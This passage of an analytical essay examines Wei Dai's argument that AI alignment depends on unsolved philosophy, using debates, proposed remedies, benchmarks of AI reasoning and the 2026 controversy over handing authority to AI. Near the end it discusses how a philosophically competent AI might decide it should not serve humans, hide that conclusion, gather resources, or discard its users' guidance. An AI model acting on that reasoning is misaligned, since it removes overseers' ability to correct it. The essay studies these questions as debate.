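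These results don't fully answer Dai, even though PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. They assume that the human answers the simplest questions correctly, and a dispute over *w* may come down to an intuition that nobody can check. A complexity class also describes a family of problems with definite answers, and nobody has stated the question of *w* in that form. Dai's strongest point is therefore that people don't know how to formulate philosophical progress as a computational problem, whatever its complexity.

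An AI might give a chemist 1,000 possible vaccines and a philosopher 1,000 arguments about *w*. The chemist can test the vaccines in a laboratory and discard those that fail. The philosopher, reading five arguments a day, would need 200 days to finish and would still have no test for discarding the bad ones.

### Would AI widen the gap?

Shah doubted that AI would make the imbalance worse. He pointed out that technology can advance faster than philosophy without AI having widened the gap. AI widens it only by speeding up technology by a larger factor than philosophy. Suppose a dangerous technology is 50 years away at the present pace. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast and philosophy twice as fast, the technology arrives in five years, after only ten years' worth of philosophy. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the technology still arrives in five years, but after 50 years'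 worth of philosophy.

He gave several reasons to expect the ratio to hold up. He thought that if advanced AI arrived soon, developers would probably create it in a way that resembled how humans developed, so it would have a similar mix of abilities. Humans are only just capable of philosophy, which may leave plenty of room for improvement. There is also a lot of philosophical writing online for AI to learn from. Shah called some of these intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

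Dai replied that there are far more scientific and engineering papers than philosophical ones. More importantly, scientists can use experiments and simulations to find out when they are wrong, so developers can push an AI hard to improve at technology without it going "off the rails". Developers would also have a commercial reason to spend more on technical ability. Shah answered that the economy already favours technology, so this would continue the present imbalance rather than worsen it. He accepted the point about experiments for AI that learns to do research directly. But if AI works through human reasoning, as in iterated amplification, he thought Dai's point was a reason to be pessimistic about solving metaphilosophy, though not clearly a reason to expect technology to gain more.

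Shah's reply about the economy answers Dai's point about spending, but not his point about experiments. A company could spend equal amounts on both subjects and still improve its AI more at the one where it can measure success. Iterated amplification may reduce this difference by making the AI imitate human reasoning, but the people in the system still get clearer feedback when working on vaccines than on *w*.

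Earlier in the exchange, Shah had suggested that a corrigible AI could help its overseer solve metaphilosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people had made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrived, the AI might not help much. Shah saw no argument that neglecting the problem now would make the AI less able to help later, and said people could simply tell the AI that they cared about it. Dai later asked what people would do if human-level AI turned out to be poor at philosophy.

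Dai still has this worry, and has repeatedly warned that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, partly because training needs massive amounts of data. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades. A later writer illustrated the danger by imagining a civilisation with the science of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460. The writer thought the outcome would depend on whether philosophy needs fundamentally different abilities from science, and on how strong the incentives are to automate philosophy.

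It may be hard to tell which of them is right even after the AI exists. Humans developed the ability to do philosophy for reasons nobody understands, and Dai conceded that AI might develop it too. But without a theory of good philosophical reasoning, people impressed by their AI's arguments about *w* would have trouble telling whether it was helping or misleading them.

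## What remedies have been proposed, and how far do they reach?

If people are bad at philosophy and AI might not improve matters, a good future has to come about some other way. In 2013 Dai could think of three ways. By the time he wrote *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, other people had suggested two more. The list now ran:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
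2. People solve metaphilosophy, and the AI uses their theory to solve philosophical problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or relies on simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
5. AI systems are corrigible to their users. Enough users care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe and win them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers.

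Dai argues that a good long-term future probably depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that each of these routes needs several things to go well at once. The corrigible AI route, for example, needs the AI to really be corrigible, enough users to care, those users to get their share, and nothing terrible to happen while they think. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, a number invented for illustration, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

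The five routes can fail for the same reason. If most people don't care about philosophy, few will pay for research on it, a worldwide pause will have little support, and users won't ask their AIs to be careful. If each route had an independent 30% chance of working, there would be an 83% chance that at least one worked, but shared causes of failure make that chance lower.

One commenter dismissed the list as an "argument from lack of imagination". Dai replied that he had listed only the ways he knew of, and that if every plausible approach still looks hard after people have tried for years, that is evidence that the problem is hard. The commenter accepted this and offered an example from physics. After succeeding with electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, physicists expected a quantum theory of gravity to follow, but half a century later they had made very little progress.

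But the commenter also gave an opposing example from physics. A mathematical flaw in the quantum theory of electromagnetism led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years, yet the theory became the most precise in physics with the flaw still unresolved. The commenter suspected that AI alignment could likewise succeed with much of the philosophy unfinished. The comparison omits that physicists could ignore the flaw because experiments kept confirming the theory's predictions. No experiment can confirm a value of *w*, the weight of a future person's life in the charity case.

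### Does a good future need hard philosophy?

Dai conceded that a pretty good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. His example of what people could miss was the chance to influence universes bigger or richer than our own. If that turns out to be impossible or not worth doing, a civilisation that never solves the problem loses nothing. The commenter who raised the objection was satisfied with this answer, but drew a weaker conclusion from it than Dai did, namely that neglecting philosophy risks losing a great deal of value, not that a pretty good future is impossible without it.

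Dai's other answer was that even a modest future can go wrong if AI corrupts people's values, and he saw few ways to prevent this apart from much more philosophical progress.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, supports the commenter. He points out that people constantly get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a remark was dishonest to whether a fetus is a person, "but life goes on". Such mistakes can be harmful, but they threaten the whole future only if they send people permanently down the wrong path. He adds that when a concept becomes hard to apply, the answer often matters less. If someone who values life comes across a self-replicating pattern in a computer, whatever makes it doubtful that the pattern is alive probably also makes it less valuable.

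This objection is convincing about the pattern but not about *w*. Future people are not a marginal case, and they may vastly outnumber us. A future full of happy humans could also contain something appalling that none of them recognise, such as simulated minds that suffer. The objection is therefore much stronger if the mistake is a missed opportunity than if it is an unnoticed harm. Telling which kind of mistake we are making requires some of the philosophy that the objection was meant to avoid.

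Shah offered history as a reason for optimism. He said that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has put people in situations their values can't handle. He added that this wasn't a very good argument, because if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we wouldn't see the change as corruption.

### Answers or a theory in advance

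Programming in the answers would protect an AI from its users' failings. If a cult persuaded a donor that future people don't matter, the AI's value of *w* would stay where its builders had set it, but it would also stay there if the builders were wrong.

Still, people who want to leave philosophy for later have to do some of it first. Dai noted that each approach to alignment has its own philosophical problems. MIRI's approach requires an account of decision-making and of uncertainty about mathematics. Christiano's requires understanding what corrigibility is and whether everything else can be built from some small core of reasoning.

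AI might make that work easier. A commenter gave early examples of computing that helped philosophers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used Conway's Life, a grid of cells in which a few simple rules produce complicated patterns, to think more clearly about free will. Another participant answered that these examples made existing ideas apparent to more people but didn't make the problems easier. That seems too dismissive of Axelrod, whose tournaments tested which strategies do well and when cooperation benefits the cooperator. But a donor deciding about *w* has a different question, which is what she owes to people who can never reciprocate.

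A theory of metaphilosophy would do more than any list of answers. Dai thought it might let an AI distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which would help it resist deliberate manipulation. The AI could also keep working on problems its builders never imagined. This assumes that such a theory exists and that people can find it in time, and Dai saw no progress toward one.

One participant doubted that philosophy can deliver what he wants from it. He thought our beliefs have no ultimate foundation, so philosophical work can show that something is probably *not* what we want but can never establish that something definitely is. A theory that could only reject things would still be useful. For example, it might rule out an argument that uses "person" in two senses, without giving any value for *w*. An AI with such a theory would make fewer bad decisions, but somebody would still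 have to make the decisions the theory couldn't settle.

### Idealised humans as the final authority

Iterated amplification is attractive because learning philosophy from people requires no theory. But it assumes that the people are worth learning from, and the obvious objection is that whatever corrupts them will also corrupt the AI. In December 2018, Dai proposed a hybrid design to deal with this, after a hint from Vladimir Nesov, another forum participant.

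1. The designers specify a group of idealised humans, people in conditions meant to make their reflection as trustworthy as possible. Dai's example is a group of exact brain simulations living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, where no powerful manipulator can reach them.
2. The designers give the AI a final goal that refers to these people, such as whatever they would conclude once their principles and their judgements about particular cases had stopped conflicting.
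3. Running the simulations would take far too much computing power. The designers therefore give the AI a hint that it can serve its final goal by learning from actual humans.
4. The AI learns from actual humans, by imitating them or by working out their values. It does this only as a means to the final goal.
5. Once it is powerful enough, the AI works out what to do directly from the final goal. If the actual humans have become corrupted by then, it can discard their guidance.

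Christiano's 2012 proposal also directed an AI toward the conclusions of a simulated person. Dai adds a separation between the authority the AI ultimately answers to and the people it learns from in the meantime.

An invented case shows the difference. In the first year, a donor tells her hybrid AI that *w* is above 0.2, the point at which the pandemic charity becomes the better choice. The AI starts at 50% and treats an honest report like this as right 80% of the time, so it becomes 80% confident that an idealised version of her would agree. Five years later, a cult has persuaded her that *w* is zero. An AI whose final goal is to do what she wants would stop favouring the pandemic charity. The hybrid AI treats her new statement as one more piece of evidence. If it considers the new statement as reliable as the old one, its confidence falls to 50%. If it has learned that the cult would have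 got her to say this whether or not it was true, its confidence stays at 80%.

Shah was sceptical, and said that in many circumstances he would trust the real people in them more than idealised people who have to reason about them from afar. Someone in a comfortable virtual village may know very little about war or serious illness. Christiano replied that idealised people can choose any experience they think would help them reach correct conclusions, whereas real people's experiences depend on technology and competition.

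Shah then agreed that he had misunderstood the point, which was to let people have an experience when they are ready for it, not to shield them from it. He still saw a difficulty, because an idealised person would probably choose not to be waterboarded, even though knowing what it is like matters for deciding how to treat someone who might be subjected to it.

Christiano's reply answers the objection as Shah first put it, but it relies on people knowing which experiences would correct them. The economist who has always believed that *w* = 0 would be just as certain in the virtual village, and would see no reason to send for a critic. The hybrid design can undo damage to people's values that happens after the designers choose their idealised humans, but it doesn't correct mistakes those humans already had.

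Timing is another limit. Until the AI can reason directly from its final goal, it follows actual people, who may do something irreversible. Dai also warned against Shah's suggestion to wait for a corrigible AI to help build the hybrid. Any corruption before the switch probably wouldn't be undone, so he wanted the design to have as much of a head start as possible.

The most serious difficulty comes from the last step, because users can't reliably correct an AI that can discard their guidance. If the designers describe the idealised humans wrongly and the AI starts ignoring everyone, the people it ignores can't tell it from an AI that has correctly noticed their corruption. Corrigibility is meant to protect people from designers' mistakes, and the hybrid design gives up some of that protection to protect people from their own mistakes. Which danger is greater depends on how often people's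 values become corrupted and how well anyone can describe the idealised humans, and nobody has measured either.

### A pause long enough to think

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity stops to work out what it wants before doing anything permanent. Dai thought he got the idea that it would last thousands or millions of years from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, but he wasn't sure who first suggested it. This pause would remove the time pressure that worried Zhu, and nobody would settle distant galaxies according to values that people might later reject.

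The proposed pause depends on everyone keeping the agreement. Suppose 1,000 governments, companies and other groups could each break it, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that nobody breaks it in a year is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the chance that it lasts a century is about 0.005%. Somebody would therefore have to enforce the pause. Whoever did so would hold enormous power for a very long time, and the experiments on power give little reason to expect them to stay as careful as they were at the start. Even if the enforcers behaved well, everyone else's values could drift during the reflection.

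A commenter suggested a looser arrangement, in which people agree only to avoid acting on philosophical answers in irreversible ways, such as filling the universe with machines that do nothing but feel pleasure. Different groups would try different answers at different times, much as one person holds several philosophies over a lifetime. The commenter admitted that this would mean giving up an astronomical amount of good if one of the irreversible plans was right.

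This is easier to follow than a halt to all technology, because most of life could carry on. But it doesn't settle what one group may do to stop another. The same commenter noted that if everyone controls a share of the universe's resources, everyone might be horrified by what somebody else does with theirs. If one group runs simulations of minds that suffer, for example, other groups have to decide whether to interfere before anybody has finished thinking about which minds matter.

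### What careful users would need

Shah favoured a route in which corrigible AIs help people who care about philosophy, and he hoped that a pause could be part of it. He and Dai disagreed about whether people can safely defer the hard questions to such a future. Christiano listed several measures that could help the users in the meantime.

One proposed remedy is to study deliberation itself, including which pressures corrupt people's values and how to avoid them. Both people and AIs could use the results. Another is to build AIs that are particularly good at helping people clarify what they really want. Christiano expected AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but he thought a lot of damage could happen before then, especially if the first systems are better at manipulating people than at helping them clarify what they want.

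He also suggested changing institutions and policies, and gave the example of default settings. The designers of a potentially manipulative technology could make a huge difference by choosing its defaults. He thought this would matter most for people who have no strong preferences about how their preferences change, or who can't see how today's choices will affect them. An AI could, by default, show every donor the best case on each side before discussing *w*. A donor who had never thought about it would see both cases, but the economist would probably turn the feature off.

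Many people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study preferred the flattering chatbot, so a company that chose a more neutral default might protect its users but lose some popularity.

Christiano's last suggestion was to give very wise people more influence, through resources, other people's trust or some other means. This requires a way to recognise who is wise, and no existing test can do that. People can withdraw their trust from someone who stops being wise, but that person keeps any resources they gained through their earlier wisdom.

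Dai objected mainly that careful users still need protection from both accidental and deliberate corruption. He hadn't seen anyone sketch a plausible way to provide it without first solving hard philosophical problems. Shah thought deliberate corruption was largely a matter of incentives, so researchers should find out whether people will have reason to corrupt each other's values and how to change that. Dai was happy to have people work on both.

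Shah then asked whether Dai's objections would equally defeat the first three routes. Dai thought not, because an AI with a theory of philosophy, or one that answers to idealised humans, could undo the corruption once it was powerful enough, perhaps by superhuman persuasion. A purely corrigible AI has only its user's wishes by which to judge whether anything needs undoing. This difference is real, but an AI that uses superhuman persuasion to restore someone's values is doing what a manipulator would do, and it must correctly identify the original values.

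### Can AI supply the missing competence?

All five routes would be easier if AI were good at philosophy. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will have to do a good deal of it, because philosophy is how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who has only thought about how to treat people and pets might have to decide whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend that person's values to pigs, but the person may still want it done in a particular way that they can't describe. Carlsmith therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy and leaves open whether it is correct philosophy.

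He divides the problem into capability and disposition. A superintelligent AI will almost certainly be able to work out how people would extend their concepts. Getting it to extend them that way when it acts is harder. Philosophy is particularly difficult to train for, because training requires a way to tell good work from bad. A forecaster can practise on questions that will be answered next month, but an ethicist gets no such feedback. Researchers can find out which opinions philosophers settle on, but those opinions may still be false.

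Carlsmith thinks people need to "take the next few steps well", but don't have to solve philosophy now or even know how they would solve it. He thinks this has always been humanity's situation. He proposes that people first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue. This takes little philosophical subtlety, since nobody needs a theory of ethics to see that killing everyone is undesirable. People can then use those AIs to prepare for more delicate questions, such as policy on space colonisation.

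Carlsmith makes an important exception for manipulation. Most of the advanced AIs that help with this later research will be in a position to manipulate the researchers, so these AIs need a good enough concept of manipulation from the start, and they have to apply it to cases that people can't understand. This brings Carlsmith close to Dai's worry about value corruption, though he is more relaxed than Dai about the rest of philosophy.

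Human-like philosophy also has human faults. An AI that extended the economist's concepts exactly as she would might still use *w* = 0 when settling space. Carlsmith acknowledges that people might reflect differently, and compares "whose version of philosophy?" with the familiar question of whose values an AI should serve. He doesn't take a strong stand on either question.

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI reasons about such subjects. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests. The most heavily weighted has a model rate 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and compares its ratings with those of experts. Another checks consistency, for example whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone. The last consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about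 decisions, mostly where someone can predict the model's choice or the model interacts with near copies of itself.

On a scale where random guessing scores 0, the best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because experts' ratings are somewhat noisy. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, without levelling off. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision questions correctly.

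This is good evidence that AI is becoming better at philosophical argument, and it weakens any expectation that AI would be hopeless at it. But the index measures something narrower than what Dai wants. Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments herself, so a model that came to share her blind spots would score higher. The economist would do very well on consistency. Cooper and colleagues also wrote 130 questions about models' attitudes to decision theory, where experts disagree, and sensibly left them out of the index. In AI safety terms, the index comes closer to measuring weak philosophical competence than the strong kind needed for *w*.

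Models do much worse at judging research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals, then tested whether models could pick the proposal in a pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50% and the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

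The researchers didn't find the task easy either. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues counted only strongly held judgements. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The final 92 pairs include only proposals whose scores were far apart.

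A commenter on *TASTE* worked out that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used very little text to reason and had no web access. The commenter thought this was too little for either to give a considered opinion. More time might well help the models, but skill at other tasks may not be enough. Baig and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 both scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own, and Opus 5 did best on the index of conceptual reasoning. There were too few pairs for the scores to show much about which model is the better judge.

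By contrast, when researchers at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures that automated tests can score, such as deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced human researchers. Dai predicted in 2019 that developers could push AI much harder wherever results expose mistakes, and so far this looks right. He also feared that philosophy would hardly advance at all, which looks too pessimistic given the rising scores for conceptual reasoning. But it remains doubtful whether anyone could tell if those scores began to reflect skill at pleasing philosophers instead of good philosophy.

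### Would a good philosopher stay aligned?

In December 2025 Dai described a deeper problem that had reduced his hope that an AI could be both aligned with humans and highly competent at philosophy. Nobody has solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true, so a competent philosopher should be unsure about it. Several of the possible answers imply that an AI shouldn't always serve people. If there is an objective morality, the AI should presumably follow it when it conflicts with serving people. If an agent's real values are whatever it would accept after full reflection, the AI has such values too, and can't be sure that they match anyone else's.

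Dai thinks a wise person in this position would gather generally useful resources, avoid anything that might turn out to be a moral catastrophe, and wait until moral philosophy is solved. A wise AI would seem to have the same reasons to do this for itself. Training it to be aligned would then penalise it for reasoning well. Dai could imagine the AI becoming convinced that there are no moral truths, since this belief causes the least trouble. It might instead say it is uncertain but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, or work out that it shouldn't be certain about serving humans and hide this.

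He saw the same conflict in corrigibility. A corrigible AI accepts correction from people, so if it is a much better philosopher than they are, it will often have to accept corrections it knows are mistaken.

Dai assumed that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence what it does, but one respondent questioned whether they have to. Developers might build some systems that do excellent philosophical research but have no sense of themselves as agents with interests. Other systems could use that research to plan for people and institutions, and a third group could just follow instructions. The respondent offered this as another way to look at the problem and wasn't sure it would remove the conflict. It would at least let researchers reward good philosophy in one system without worrying about that system's loyalty. The people or systems that received the philosophy would still have to decide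 what to do when it implied that they were wrong.

Uncertainty may also support oversight. An AI that doubts whether serving people is right should also doubt its own moral reasoning, especially if training may have distorted that reasoning in ways the AI can't detect. Similarly, a newly appointed judge can have serious doubts about the law and still think that replacing it with personal opinions would be worse. This argument is good while people can catch the AI's mistakes. It weakens as the AI's judgement improves and theirs doesn't, which is the situation Dai has in mind.

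### Handing decisions to AI

Dai pointed out in 2018 that AI might also be an opportunity. People could use it to strengthen their own safeguards, such as moral reflection, or they could transfer power from humans, who are probably unsafe, to new AIs designed from the start to be safe. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly over an idea very similar to the second.

Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also included past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend.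 In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

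Rivals took the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task end to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026),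 in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer Amodei's support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

As Mills describes it, the case for handing over starts with examples such as self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This is a good argument about driving because anyone can count accidents, but there is no such count for *w*. An AI could have a perfect record on the road and in the laboratory and still be as wrong as the economist about future people, and nobody could tell from that record.

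For the same reason, Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but hard to maintain. An AI that divides a health budget from beginning to end is completing a task, but it also has to decide how much to spend on vaccines for diseases that don't exist yet. That decision sets a value of *w*, even if no one asked the AI to choose one.

Amodei also gave a reason for keeping people in charge however well AI decides. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that more efficient decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. Dai, by contrast, doubts the judgment of the people who would be in charge. Democratic control is a sensible protection against one corrupted ruler, but it protects much less against a mistake that most voters share, and people who aren't born yet can't vote against it.

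Many of those who expect a handover don't appear to have chosen it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard that AI companies share a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force behind society. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* that he urged his audience to reject it, and explained that people in the industry agree that this is inevitable, not that it is good. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), someone who builds AI at a large company says that he doesn't prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but can see no other outcome once superintelligence exists. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handing over, though she had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote about it.

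A handover of this kind would lack what made Dai's suggestion attractive, which was that people would deliberately give power to AIs designed to be safer than humans. If power passes to AI because nobody thinks they can stop it, it will go to whichever systems companies happen to have built, and tests of those systems' philosophical judgement still compare them with the humans they would replace.
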